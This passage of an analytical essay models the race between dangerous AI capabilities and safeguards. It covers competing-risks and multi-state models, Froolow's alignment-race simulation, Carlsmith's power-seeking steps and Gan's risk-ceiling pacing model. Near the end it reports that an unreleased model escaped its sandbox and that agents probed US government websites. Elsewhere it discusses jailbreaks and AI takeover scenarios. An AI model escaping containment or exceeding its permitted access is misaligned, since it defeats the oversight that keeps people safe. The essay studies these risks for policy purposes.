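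Each move has its own hazard, so the safeguard's hazard can change when the capability arrives. It might rise, because researchers can test their filters against the real system and legislators have a visible danger to respond to. It might fall if the developer shifts staff from safety research to selling its new product. A working safeguard might also raise the hazard of the capability by making a company more willing to build it.

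Adding states to a competing-risks model doesn't change its answers about the first event. Llopis-Cardona, Armero and Sanfélix-Gimeno (2023), in *Estimating disease incidence rates and transition probabilities in elderly patients*, fitted a competing-risks model and a multi-state model to data on 34,491 people who had left hospital after breaking a hip. The two models gave identical estimates for the transitions they shared. The multi-state model also estimated the risk of death after a second fracture, which the competing-risks model could not.

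The four-state model has a close counterpart in medicine. *Data Preparation, Estimation and Prediction in Multi-State Models*, by Putter, de Wreede and colleagues, is the manual for a widely used software package. It includes records of 2,279 transplant patients who could recover, suffer an adverse event, or do both in either order. Each patient's record gives the date of every event or of the last check-up. A table of AI capabilities and safeguards would need the same columns.

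Four states are too few if what happens after both events depends on which came first. In a model of breast cancer, Putter and colleagues note that the death rate of patients whose cancer has returned both near the original tumour and elsewhere may depend on which recurrence came first. They therefore split "both" into two states, one for each order. The same split would make sense for AI if, for example, criminals could copy a model during the exposure gap and keep using it after the developer had added a filter. The four-state model also has no transition for a safeguard that later fails. If someone found a jailbreak that defeated the filter, the world would return from "both" to "capability only", so the model would need a hazard for that transition.

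### Whether the model remembers

In a Markov model, the hazards depend on the current state and sometimes on the time since the start, but not on the route to that state or the time spent in it. In a semi-Markov model, the hazards depend on the time spent in the current state. Putter and colleagues call the two approaches "clock forward" and "clock reset", because in the second the clock returns to zero at every change of state.

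The difference matters for forecasts made during an exposure gap. If the safeguard has a constant hazard of 0.5 a year once the capability exists, it takes two years on average to arrive, and as long as the gap continues, the chance that it arrives in the next six months is 22%. A more realistic response might begin with a year of research, when no safeguard can arrive, and then have a hazard of 1.0 a year. The average is still two years, but the chance of a safeguard in the first six months is zero, and once the first year has passed, the chance in the next six months is 39%.

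A model can also use both clocks. *Exploring different research questions via complex multi-state models*, a study of antidepressant prescriptions among women with breast cancer, calls this a "clock mix". It suggests measuring the risk of death from the start of follow-up, and the chance of starting or stopping medication from the latest change. For AI, the capability's hazard could depend on the calendar date, as computing power grows. Once the capability arrives, the safeguard's hazard could depend on the time since then.

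The hazard can depend even on the time spent in an earlier state. Williams, Lewsey and colleagues (2016), in *Cost-effectiveness Analysis in R Using a Multi-state Modeling Survival Analysis Framework*, checked for this in a leukaemia trial with 810 patients by adding the time before the disease progressed to their model of death after progression. Each additional year without progression lowered the later hazard of death by about 59%, so they rejected the Markov model. The equivalent for AI would be a faster response to a capability that arrives in 2032 than to one that arrives in 2027, because safety researchers would have had five more years to prepare.

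The Aalen–Johansen estimator correctly estimates the share of cases in each state at a given time even if the process has memory, and so isn't Markov. Mao (2026) explains why in *Aalen-Johansen as an augmented IPCW estimator*. The estimator equals a weighted average of the cases whose state is known, plus a correction based on a Markov prediction. In large samples, the correction averages out to zero even when the prediction is wrong. This protection doesn't extend to conditional forecasts, such as the chance that a safeguard will follow within a year of the capability.

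### A better order or a faster response

To connect the order with harm, we can add catastrophe as a fifth state, which the world can enter only from "capability only" and never leaves. In this invented example, the hazards per year are:

- 0.3 for the capability, with or without the safeguard
- 0.2 for the safeguard before the capability exists, and 0.5 afterwards
- 0.1 for a catastrophe while the capability exists without the safeguard

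The simulation still works if the computer applies the same two steps to the hazards of the new state after each move. With constant hazards, though, two divisions and a multiplication give the probability of catastrophe. The capability comes first with probability 0.3/0.5, or 0.60. The safeguard then has a hazard of 0.5 and the catastrophe a hazard of 0.1, so the catastrophe comes before the safeguard with probability 0.1/0.6, or one in six. The total probability of catastrophe is 0.60 × 1/6, or 0.100.

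The full model also gives the probability of being in each state over time:

| Years from now | Neither | Capability only | Safeguard only | Both | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 17% | 13% | 8% | 1% |
| 2 | 37% | 20% | 18% | 22% | 3% |
| 5 | 8% | 10% | 14% | 60% | 8% |
| 10 | 1% | 1% | 4% | 84% | 10% |

The probability of being exposed peaks at 20% after about 1.8 years, and three quarters of the total risk of catastrophe falls within the first five years.

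Faster work on the safeguard before the capability arrives makes it more likely to arrive first, while a faster response afterwards doesn't change the order. The next table shows the effect of doubling each hazard in turn. Histories in which the safeguard comes first count as zero in the average exposure.

| Change | Capability first | Average exposure | Catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 12.0 months | 10.0% |
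| Early safeguard hazard doubles to 0.4 | 43% | 8.6 months | 7.1% |
| Later safeguard hazard doubles to 1.0 | 60% | 6.5 months | 5.5% |

Doubling the later hazard doesn't change the order, but it prevents more catastrophes than doubling the early hazard. In this model, the probability of catastrophe is 0.1 a year multiplied by the average exposure in years. A faster response shortens every exposure gap, while faster early work removes some gaps and leaves the others as long as before. When harm builds up with time, a faster response can therefore prevent more harm than a better order. Someone who judged policies only by their effect on the order would see no value in doubling the later hazard.

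The strength of this result depends on what each doubling costs. Doubling adds 0.5 a year to the later hazard but only 0.2 to the early one. If the same money bought an extra 0.2 a year in either period, the probability of catastrophe would be 7.1% with faster early work and 7.5% with a faster response, so improving the order would be slightly better. The case for a faster response therefore depends on the response being easier to speed up than the early work. That is plausible where people can prepare for it cheaply, for instance by drafting emergency rules in advance, and less plausible where the safeguard needs a scientific discovery.

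The result also depends on the hazard of catastrophe during the gap. Doubling the early hazard cuts the risk by 29% however dangerous the gap is. Doubling the later hazard cuts the risk by 45% when the hazard of catastrophe is 0.1 a year, but by less when it is higher, because catastrophe is then more likely to happen before even a fast response is finished. When the hazard of catastrophe is above 0.75 a year, doubling the early hazard cuts the risk more.

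Giving the process memory makes little difference here. With the semi-Markov response described above, a year of research followed by a hazard of 1.0, the probability of catastrophe is 10.6% instead of 10.0%. When the yearly danger is fairly low, the probability depends mainly on the average length of the gap, which is the same in both versions.

### Adding a step risk

So far the example contains only a state risk. Some capabilities might also bring a step risk. As before, let $p$ be the probability that a catastrophe happens immediately if the capability arrives without its safeguard. If it doesn't, the world remains exposed as before. With $r$ for the later safeguard hazard and $\lambda$ for the hazard of catastrophe, the total is

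$$P(\text{catastrophe}) = \frac{h_C}{h_C + h_S}\left[p + (1 - p)\frac{\lambda}{\lambda + r}\right]$$

The first factor is the probability that the capability comes first, and it multiplies both kinds of risk. The response hazard $r$ appears only in the second term inside the brackets, so a faster response does not reduce the step risk.

| Step risk, $p$ | No change | Early safeguard hazard doubled | Later safeguard hazard doubled |
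|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10.0% | 7.1% | 5.5% |
| 5% | 12.5% | 8.9% | 8.2% |
| 9% | 14.5% | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 20% | 20.0% | 14.3% | 16.4% |

Doubling the later hazard prevents more catastrophes when the step risk is below about 9%, and doubling the early hazard prevents more when it is above that. Two people could therefore agree on every hazard in the model and still recommend opposite policies if one thinks the step risk is 5% and the other thinks it is 20%.

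Some recent models of AI risk include both kinds of hazard in a slightly different form. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models an irreversible loss of human control over AI. In this model, state hazard builds up with every month spent at a given level of capability, and step hazard builds up with every unit of capability gained, because each stronger AI system has unknown properties. Slowing down therefore adds state hazard and leaves step hazard unchanged, while a pause stops step hazard from building up for as long as the pause lasts.

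In the baseline of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), uncontrolled development has a 75% probability of catastrophe over the whole period of rapid progress. The two kinds of hazard contribute equally, so each alone would give 50%. An equal split in the four-state example would mean a step risk of one in six, which is well above 9% and the same as the state risk that follows when the capability comes first. The probability of catastrophe would then be 13.1% if the early hazard were doubled and 14.5% if the later one were, so the better order would have the lower risk. However, the equal split is one of the model's assumptions, and no record of past catastrophes could confirm it.

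## A simulated race between alignment and catastrophe

Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, ran a race similar to the four-state example, but with forecasts from real people instead of invented hazards. Bates surveyed the AI risk community in 2022 and entered the resulting model in a contest held to challenge the views of Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder. The question was how likely people are to lose control of artificial general intelligence (AGI), with catastrophic results, if developers build it by 2070. *Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* gives the closing date as 31 May 2023.

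### Six steps without a clock

Froolow began with the best-known model of the problem, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). It splits the route to catastrophe by 2070 into six steps and gives each a probability that assumes the earlier steps have happened.

| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Developers can affordably build AI that beats the best people at powerful tasks, makes plans, and understands what gaining power would achieve | 65% |
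| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making an unsafe version that still looks attractive to deploy | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
| Nearly all of humanity permanently loses power | 40% |
| This is an existential catastrophe, a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% |

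These probabilities multiply to about 5%. Carlsmith called the numbers unstable, and by May 2022 he had raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. The contest assumed that AGI would arrive, which roughly removes the first step and raises the original 5% to 7.9%.

The only time variable in this model is the 2070 deadline. The calculation is the same whether researchers solve alignment in 2045 or in 2065. Froolow compares this to watching one hurdler alone on a track and asking whether they finish, when the outcome depends on who finishes first.

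The idea of accounting for timing came from *Safety timelines*, a post by the research group Apart Research. For each year, it multiplies the chance that AGI arrives that year by the average estimate of the probability of doom and the chance that no working alignment solution exists yet. Adding up the years gives the earlier formula for the chance that one event comes before another, here AGI before alignment, multiplied by the chance that AGI without alignment ends in doom.

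### How the simulation works

Froolow's model has three competitors:

- **Out-of-control AI.** This follows Carlsmith's steps, but each step now takes time as well as having a probability.
- **Alignment.** This finishes when researchers find a solution so complete that the risk of losing control falls to zero.
- **Unrelated catastrophe.** This covers lasting totalitarian rule, which can begin at any time, and extinction from causes such as asteroids or pandemics, which the model counts only after AGI arrives. It also includes a single test for whether someone deliberately uses AI to cause a catastrophe.

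The survey had 42 respondents, recruited through the blog Astral Codex Ten and the forums LessWrong and the EA Forum. For each simulated race, the computer picks dates at random from their answers, works out when each competitor would finish, and records the winner. It repeats this thousands of times. Froolow treated a missing alignment date as "never", so alignment can't win a race that uses one of those answers.

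Froolow kept the probability of each step fixed at the survey's average, so any change in the result had to come from timing. A companion essay used the same survey but varied the step probabilities. That essay won a third prize, according to Coefficient Giving's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest*.

### The results

When the model ignored timing, the survey's answers gave a 9.8% risk of an out-of-control AI catastrophe. Adding the race between alignment and catastrophe lowered the risk to 6.7%. Froolow's essay at one point describes this change as an increase of about 30%, but its figures show a decrease of 32%.

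The median date for catastrophe was between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Froolow asked the question, and the median for alignment was 2060. About 20% of respondents put alignment strictly before catastrophe. The simulation gives those answers some weight, whereas comparing only the medians would suggest that alignment arrives three to six years too late.

Only one respondent expected alignment before AGI, so nearly everyone who expected alignment also expected an exposure gap first. They disagreed about whether the gap would end before a catastrophe. In the four-state model, this is the race between alignment and catastrophe that starts once the world enters the "capability only" state. Even a confident forecast that the capability will come first doesn't settle the outcome of that race.

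The median of 2060 probably covers only some of the respondents. Among those who thought alignment possible within a century, 65% expected it before catastrophe. If that 65% makes up only about 20% of the whole sample, or slightly more, then well under half of the sample thought alignment possible within a century, and the median for the whole sample would be much later than 2060, or "never".

### Where the missing risk went

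Simulating the race removed about a third of the AI catastrophes, although only a fifth of respondents put alignment first. Part of the difference arises because, as Froolow notes, quite a lot of the probability moved to the third competitor, other bad outcomes such as nuclear war and totalitarian rule. These lower the risk from AI in the same way that deaths from other causes lower the number of second hip operations. They don't make anyone safer, so the fall of 3.1 percentage points overstates the improvement in safety.

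The sampling may account for some of the rest, because one race can combine dates from different people. Suppose one respondent expects catastrophe in 2040 and alignment in 2050, and another expects them in 2060 and 2070. Neither puts alignment first, but it still wins a quarter of the races, when the computer draws the first person's date for alignment and the second person's date for catastrophe. If instead the first respondent expects alignment in 2070 and the second expects it in 2050, half of the respondents put alignment first, but it still wins only a quarter of the races. Mixing dates therefore understates the risk if people who expect an early catastrophe also tend to expect early alignment, and overstates it if they tend to expect late alignment.

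Running thousands of simulated races also can't make up for a small survey. Twenty per cent of 42 respondents is about eight people. Even in a random sample, that share would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points either way, and this sample wasn't random because the respondents chose to take part.

### AGI in 2024 and AGI in 2070

Froolow also ran the model with the arrival of AGI fixed at each end of the range, 2024 and 2070. The later date roughly halved the risk of an out-of-control catastrophe, because researchers had 46 more years to solve alignment. Each year of delay added about 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a good future with AI, though Froolow doubted the model was sophisticated enough to support this figure.

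That is a tenth of the one percentage point a year that McAleese guessed for alignment research. Froolow's model also ignores extinction from other causes until AGI arrives, so a longer wait adds no risk from a pandemic or an asteroid strike. Including McAleese's figure for other human-made dangers, about 0.08 percentage points a year, would cancel most of the gain. The model is therefore weak evidence for delay, even though delay helps in it.

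Modelling the race also changes the result less when catastrophe comes early. If AGI arrives soon and catastrophe follows quickly, few of the simulated alignment dates come before it, so the result is close to Carlsmith's simple multiplication.

### Whether catastrophe is a narrow target

Carlsmith's model might have been too optimistic before Froolow added timing to it. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares argues that the model's structure makes catastrophe look unlikely because six things must all go wrong. Someone who is unsure about each step and gives it 50% gets a total of 1 in 64, or about 1.6%, whatever the subject. With three steps, the total would be 12.5%.

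The same method can make survival look unlikely. Soares supposes that humanity needs at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy alignment problem, and a competent research culture. Multiplying probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% for these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. These numbers are only illustrative, but Soares estimated a 77% chance of catastrophe using a three-step version of Carlsmith's argument.

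Part of the problem is that the steps are correlated. A world in which the first few have come true probably has some underlying cause, such as incompetent institutions, that makes the later ones likely too. People who judge each step separately tend to miss this. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) similarly argues that the relationships between the layers of another model of AI risk make doom more likely than it first appears.

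Carlsmith replied that some arguments do need every step. Someone who predicts a lottery win followed by a lightning strike during a shark attack should multiply the probabilities. Carlsmith also doubted that survival requires all three of Soares's conditions, since people might, for example, solve an easy alignment problem in less than 20 years. But Carlsmith accepted that worlds with a trillion dollars of damage might be more closely tied to worlds where humanity loses power, and was considering a higher probability for that step.

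In Froolow's race, the AI still has to complete all of Carlsmith's steps, while alignment only needs enough time. If Soares is right, this makes the 6.7% too low. However, survey respondents also estimated the overall risk directly, and their answers roughly matched the product of their estimates for each step. For out-of-control AI, the direct figure was 9.7%, almost the same as the 9.8% the model gives when it leaves out timing. Breaking the problem into steps does not seem to have lowered these respondents' estimates much.

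### Counting alignment twice

That close match creates a more serious problem for the simulation. Someone estimating the overall risk of an AI catastrophe would normally allow for the chance that researchers solve alignment in time. Carlsmith did so when judging how hard alignment would be, noting that 50 years is a long time to make progress. If the respondents did the same, their 9.7% already excludes cases where alignment is solved first, and the simulation removes those cases again.

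Froolow tried to prevent double counting by separating two kinds of success. The alignment step on the AI competitor's track covers worlds where alignment is trivially easy, and the separate alignment competitor covers worlds where it is hard but possible. But Froolow acknowledged that respondents had understood the survey's question about alignment in different ways, so their answers may not follow this division. Any double counting makes the 6.7% too low. If all the respondents had already allowed for timely alignment, that part of the reduction should disappear.

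Other catastrophes raise the same difficulty. Some respondents assumed that no other disaster would happen first, and others didn't. Froolow thought this made the answers slightly too high on average, which is true for the model without a clock. But the race simulation subtracts other disasters itself, so it needs answers that assume none happens first. Where respondents had already allowed for other disasters, the simulation subtracts them a second time, which again makes the result too low.

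### One perfect solution

Treating alignment as a single, perfect event biases the risk estimate in both directions. A real solution might fail on a later system or leave some risk behind, so setting the risk to zero forever makes the estimate too low. But an imperfect solution that arrives sooner might keep people safe enough, so waiting for a perfect one makes the estimate too high. Froolow later thought the definition had been overzealous.

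In an exploratory version, Froolow also let a less demanding safeguard win the race. This safeguard was a test that shows whether an AI is aligned before anyone exposes it to high-stakes situations, so that governments could ban systems that failed. The change moved a large share of the probability from AI catastrophe to alignment, and Froolow guessed that a plausible model of alignment in several stages might halve the risk again. The guess depends on governments acting on the test, which is a separate event that could also come too late.

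Several of the survey's other faults probably make the estimate too high. People who read forums about AI risk are likely to be more worried than other informed people. Some respondents who left the alignment date blank may not have meant "never". Froolow moved every AGI date after 2070 earlier to fit the contest's question but left the alignment dates unchanged, which made AGI more likely to arrive first in the simulation.

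The sizes of these biases are unknown, so we can't assume they cancel out. The double counting is the most worrying because it affects the comparison the model was built to make. The simulation shows that uncertainty about order can change an estimate of risk by a third, but it doesn't establish that the real risk is lower than people thought.

### Whether time is what alignment needs

In Froolow's model, progress on alignment depends on how much time has passed. If researchers mainly lack money or expertise, they might achieve little in an extra decade without either, and the run with AGI in 2070 would exaggerate the benefit of waiting. If governments responded to more capable AI by funding safety research, alignment could speed up after AGI arrived. Froolow's model can't represent this response, though the four-state model can.

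AI may also change how much researchers can do in a year. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* forecasts that automation will make most areas of capabilities research ten times faster before it does the same for most areas of safety research. During that interval, each year would bring much more progress towards danger than towards alignment. A simulation using dates from a 2022 survey that didn't allow for this would overestimate the chance that alignment comes first.

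The survey's dates are now outdated. In 2026, one forecaster at the AI Futures Project moved the median date for an automated coder, an AI that a company would rather keep than its entire human software team, from late 2029 to mid-2028. A colleague's forecast moved by a similar amount, and both changes came within about three months of the group publishing its previous model. An automated coder need not cause a catastrophe, but these forecasts make a median catastrophe date in the mid-2050s look too late. If only the catastrophe dates moved earlier, alignment would come first in fewer simulations and the risk would rise back towards 9.8%. If the alignment dates also moved earlier by the same number of years, the order would stay the same.

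## The view that safety builds up alongside capability

In Froolow's simulation, alignment is a single event that removes all the risk. In practice, safety methods often improve a little at a time. Refusal rates rose from one OpenAI model to the next, for example, with no identifiable date on which the safeguard arrived. Some researchers therefore leave out the arrival date and model safety as a stock of knowledge that grows alongside capability. The hazard of catastrophe falls as this stock grows.

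In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, asked developers to improve their models more slowly "so that risk prevention has time to keep up". How much they would need to slow down depends on how much protection a month of safety research provides, which nobody has measured. The economist Li Gan built a model around this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. Gan asks whether a regulator can promise both that the monthly hazard of catastrophe will stay below a ceiling and that no capability will arrive more than a set number of months late.

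### Capability, knowledge and hazard

The model follows a leading AI company from the automated coder to an AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually every mental task. An index of capability, $F$, rises from 0 to 1 over this period. The company divides its computing power among customers, capability research and safety research. If $K$ is its total computing power and $x$ is the share for capability research, capability grows at the rate

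$$\dot F = \phi(F)\,(xK)^{\varepsilon}$$

The dot means change per month. In Gan's scenario $\varepsilon$ is one half, so the company needs four times the computing power to double its research speed. The factor $\phi(F)$, the research productivity of a model of capability $F$, rises tenfold over the period because better models speed up the research that produces their successors.

Safety knowledge, $S$, grows at the rate

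$$\dot S = \sigma\,y(s)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the knowledge that a month of safety research adds at the usual share of computing power, 5%, and $y(s)$ adjusts it for other shares $s$. Gan assumes that half of the usual learning needs no dedicated computing power, since engineers learn by studying models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the share. Moving all the company's computing power into safety research would multiply the share by 20 but the rate of learning by only 2.74.

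The hazard of catastrophe is

$$\lambda = \left[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot F\right]e^{-S}$$

The first term in the brackets is the state hazard and the second is the step hazard. Safety knowledge reduces both by the same proportion. Adding $\ln 2$, or 0.69, to $S$ halves the hazard, so we can count safety knowledge in halvings. More knowledge always lowers the hazard but never brings it to zero.

At full speed, the company gives 50% of its computing power to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and it covers the whole period in 18 months. Because its computing power doubles every six months and better models speed up progress further, the company crosses the upper half of the capability range in the last three months. Gan assumes that three quarters of the danger falls in those three months.

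### Where the numbers come from

Most of the scenario's main figures come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of proposals that this forecasting group published in August 2026. It gives the US government four options:

1. Pause improvements in capability for a time, for example by making companies spend all their computing power on serving outside customers.
2. Set minimum shares of computing power, such as 70% for outside customers and 25% for safety research that the company publishes.
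3. Allow companies to use only older models for AI research, such as those that finished training at least nine months earlier.
4. Cap the risk itself, for example at a 1% chance of existential catastrophe per company per month, as judged by outside assessors.

Regulators would struggle to tell safety research from capability research, and much work mixes the two. The publication rule in the second option addresses this problem. A company that has to publish its results would gain little from disguising capability research as safety research, because its competitors would benefit too.

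The AI Futures Project considers the risk cap the best option if assessors can carry it out well. In its example, going from the automated coder to AI that outperforms experts takes 1.5 years at full speed, with a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover. With the cap, the risk falls to around 40% and the United States stays ahead of China, which the group estimates would need about a year to catch up if American progress stopped. It offers the risk figures "for the sake of example" and says it is highly uncertain about both the speed of progress and the difficulty of alignment.

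Gan uses the fall in risk from 75% to 40% to estimate how productive safety research is. The calculation treats the cap as a 12-month pause at the start, during which safety research continues at its usual share and computing power stays constant. Total hazard falls from 1.39 to 0.51, which requires each month of research to remove 8.3% of all later hazard. This figure, the scenario's "fitted" productivity, is based on one group's example and Gan's interpretation of it, not on an experiment.

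### A ceiling and a deadline

Gan sets the ceiling at a hazard of 0.0492 a month for the whole industry, or about 1.6% for each of three companies. The deadline allows every capability to arrive up to 12 months late. Whether the company can meet both depends on the last and most dangerous model:

1. Without any safety knowledge, the final model would have a state hazard of 2.82 a month, about 57 times the ceiling.
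2. To reduce it by a factor of 57, the company needs $\ln 57$, or about 4.05, of safety knowledge. This is 5.8 halvings.
3. With all its computing power in safety research, the company takes 2.9 months per halving, and 17.2 months for all of them.
4. The period lasts 18 months at full speed and the deadline adds 12, so at most 30 months are available.

At the fitted productivity, the company has enough time to gain the safety knowledge it needs. But if safety research were less than 17.2/30, or 0.57, times as productive, the company would still lack that knowledge after 30 months under any policy. The minimum productivity is higher in practice, because 0.57 assumes the company spends everything on safety research, in which case it never builds the final model.

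The margin depends heavily on the example figures. If the AI Futures Project had guessed that its risk cap would lower the risk to 60% instead of 40%, and the model were refitted in the same way with the same ceiling, the required knowledge would take 31.5 months and no policy could keep both promises. The 75% matters less. Gan cites forecasters who put the chance of an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%, and surveys of AI researchers with medians of 5 to 10%, but starting from a lower figure scales down the hazard and the ceiling together, which leaves the 0.57 unchanged.

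The 40% figure now looks optimistic even to some people close to it. *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* (Westover, 2026), a post on the AI Futures Project's own blog, argues that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing case that a model capable of great harm is safe. Assessors would have to rely on unprincipled judgements, under strong pressure to let companies continue. If the cap does less in practice than the example assumes, a model fitted to the example overstates how much a year of research achieves.

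The deadline may fail for a different reason. In the calibration of *Agreements Have a Clock*, a halted leader keeps its lead for 12 months, mainly because a follower makes most of its early progress by copying. If the follower keeps racing, a risk ceiling lowers the leader's chance of causing a catastrophe but raises the world's overall chance of one, because the leader slows late in the period and the follower can catch up when its AI is very capable.

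### Learn, then replay

Gan also gives a policy that keeps both promises. For the first 12 months, the company uses all its computing power for safety research and does not increase capability. It then develops AI exactly as it would have at full speed, but a year later.

This works because computing power keeps growing during the wait. After a year the company has four times as much, so 12.5% of it can do the work that 50% would have done before. The other 87.5% can go to safety research, so that research continues at almost the maximum rate while the company builds its models. Under this policy, both promises hold as long as safety research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed.

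At that minimum, the policy leaves an 8% probability of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the fitted scenario. If research at full speed were also only 0.69 times as productive, the full-speed risk would be about 88%, so the policy would reduce risk by even more than in the headline comparison. At the fitted productivity, the policy leaves a risk of 2%.

Under this policy, customers receive nothing until the company finishes its final model in month 30, so they lose all the value of the first two years of service. Over five years the loss is only 13%, because services from the later, stronger models are worth much more. Better evidence about safety research would reduce this loss. A regulator who could be sure of the fitted productivity could choose a policy with 7.5 months of initial learning, which would reduce the five-year value by 4.1%. That policy would leave a risk of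 8%, because it is designed only to meet the ceiling.

The ceiling offers little protection on its own. A hazard that stayed at 0.0492 a month for 30 months would give a 77% probability of catastrophe, slightly higher than at full speed. Learning first is much safer because it keeps the hazard well below the ceiling for most of the period.

A more serious weakness is the assumption that lessons from the first AI model still protect people from the last. If half of that knowledge became useless as capability rose across the range, the policy would work only if safety research were more productive than the fitted value. Whether methods developed on today's AI models will carry over to much stronger ones is one of the main disagreements in alignment research, and the answer has to be assumed in the modelling.

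### Knowledge before capability

The order of arrival survives in this model, but it applies to levels. For every level of capability, the ceiling implies an amount of safety knowledge that the company must have before it gets there. If $\bar c$ is the ceiling and $\lambda_0(F)$ is the hazard at full pace without any safety knowledge, the requirement is

$$S \ge \ln\frac{\lambda_0(F)}{\bar c}$$

The table applies Gan's equations to four levels. The full-speed column uses the fitted productivity, and the last column uses 0.69 times that productivity.

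| Capability | Month reached at full speed | Halvings needed | Halvings at full speed | Halvings if the company learns first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 11.0 | 0.5 | 1.4 | 5.3 |
| 50% | 15.1 | 3.0 | 1.9 | 6.2 |
| 75% | 17.0 | 5.0 | 2.1 | 6.6 |
| 100% | 18.0 | 6.8 | 2.2 | 6.8 |

The final requirement is one more halving than the 5.8 calculated earlier, because a company that advances at full pace adds a step hazard as large as the state hazard.

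At full speed, safety is ahead of what it needs to be when capability is at 25%, but behind by the time capability reaches 50%. A model with one capability and one safeguard could not show this change. Because of the change, early success is weak evidence of how the period will end. In month 11, the company has more than twice the safety knowledge it needs, yet it breaks the ceiling two months later.

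At its usual share, the company takes about eight months per halving, so it would complete the three halvings needed for 50% capability in month 24. That is nine months after the capability arrives, in month 15. For the final model, the knowledge would come 37 months late.

Lateness is also a matter of degree in Gan's model. A company one halving short faces twice the permitted hazard, and a company a tenth of a halving short exceeds the ceiling by 7%. In a race with a single safeguard, by contrast, there is no protection until the safeguard arrives. Because the hazard varies smoothly and a regulator chooses the ceiling, a different ceiling would change which requirements the company meets in time.

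### When extra time helps

Pausing gives researchers time to learn, but people remain exposed to the current model while they wait. Gan writes the value of a short pause, per month, as

$$v = mA - w$$

where $m$ is the knowledge gained in a month, $A$ is the total hazard still ahead, and $w$ is the monthly hazard of standing still. At the start of the period, with safety research at its usual share, this is 0.086 × 1.386 − 0.002, or 0.117. A month's pause therefore removes 0.117 from a total hazard of 1.386. The value falls as the company advances, and after month 15.9 a pause does more harm than good, because the current model is already dangerous and little hazard remains for new knowledge to reduce.

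Bostrom's 2026 paper on the timing of superintelligence includes a model with several phases in which a later pause can be worth more, because stronger AI models can make safety research more productive. Gan tests this with a 12-month pause that moves all capability research into safety. If knowledge keeps its value, pausing at the start is best, even when research becomes three times as productive by the end. If research speeds up that much but half the knowledge is lost along the way, the best time to start the pause is month 9.2. The benefit of waiting is modest, as the risk falls to 27% instead of 30%, and a company that waits may exceed the ceiling before it pauses.

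Economists Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) also separate state risk from step risk. Gan uses this distinction to ask what happens if safety research achieves nothing. The total hazard over the period is then

$$H = \int_0^1 \frac{h(F)}{\dot F}\,dF + \int_0^1 k(F)\,dF$$

Slowing down increases the first part and leaves the second unchanged, so it raises the probability of catastrophe. Minimum shares of computing power that delay the final model by a year raise it by 5.4 percentage points.

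An early pause is an exception. Even if researchers learn nothing during a 12-month pause at the start, the risk falls by 4.7 points, because the company restarts with more computing power and moves faster through the most dangerous levels. This assumes that doubling the speed of progress only doubles the step hazard. If the hazard rises faster than that, a possibility Trammell and Aschenbrenner consider, the faster progress after a pause could add risk. Bostrom also lists a build-up of unused computing power among the ways a pause can backfire.

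These disagreements about timing affect the choice among the AI Futures Project's options. Gan compared them under ten different assumptions about how safety research works, with each set to use a year of delay at the fitted productivity:

| Rule | Change in the probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Minimum shares for customers and safety | 15 to 71 points lower |
| Pause, with research moved to safety | 21 to 68 points lower |
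| Older models for AI research | from 12 points higher to 36 points lower |
| Risk ceiling | from 24 points higher to 74 points lower |

The AI Futures Project objected to fixed shares because most of the time they gain comes while AI is still fairly weak, and it expected time with stronger models to be more valuable. In Gan's comparison, rules that move computing power into safety research early are the most reliable. Late delay does better when stronger models make safety research more productive, or when danger continues after the company has built its final model. A regulator who doesn't know which assumptions are right has good reason to prefer the first two rules, even though a risk ceiling has the best possible result.

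### The company pauses of 2026

During 2026, two leading companies began to hold back capability until their safety work improved. In August, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. OpenAI paused again in September after its agents acted in unexpected ways on US government websites, and promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards", according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). OpenAI later said that this pause ended on 1 October.

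OpenAI also delayed the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Its head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. On the same day, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed that companies should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This rule would require a set level of evidence before developers move to the next level of capability. But the company called a rigorous safety case an aspiration, and it has no measure of how much hazard a given document removes.

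Anthropic announced its own delay on 30 November. Amodei wrote that the company had postponed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Pretraining is the first and broadest stage of training, and weights are the numbers that make up a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage, where Amodei calls the delay "very substantial" for a race in which American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

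The AI Futures Project estimated a much smaller effect. *Reacting to Dario's “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) reports that the group's model gives a median delay to dangerous capabilities of 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic postponed one training run but did not stop its other research. The group expects a larger effect from waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model to develop the next one, because they slow every round of improvement. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of limiting capability research to 15% of computing power from January 2027.

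| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2 to 3 days to dangerous capabilities |
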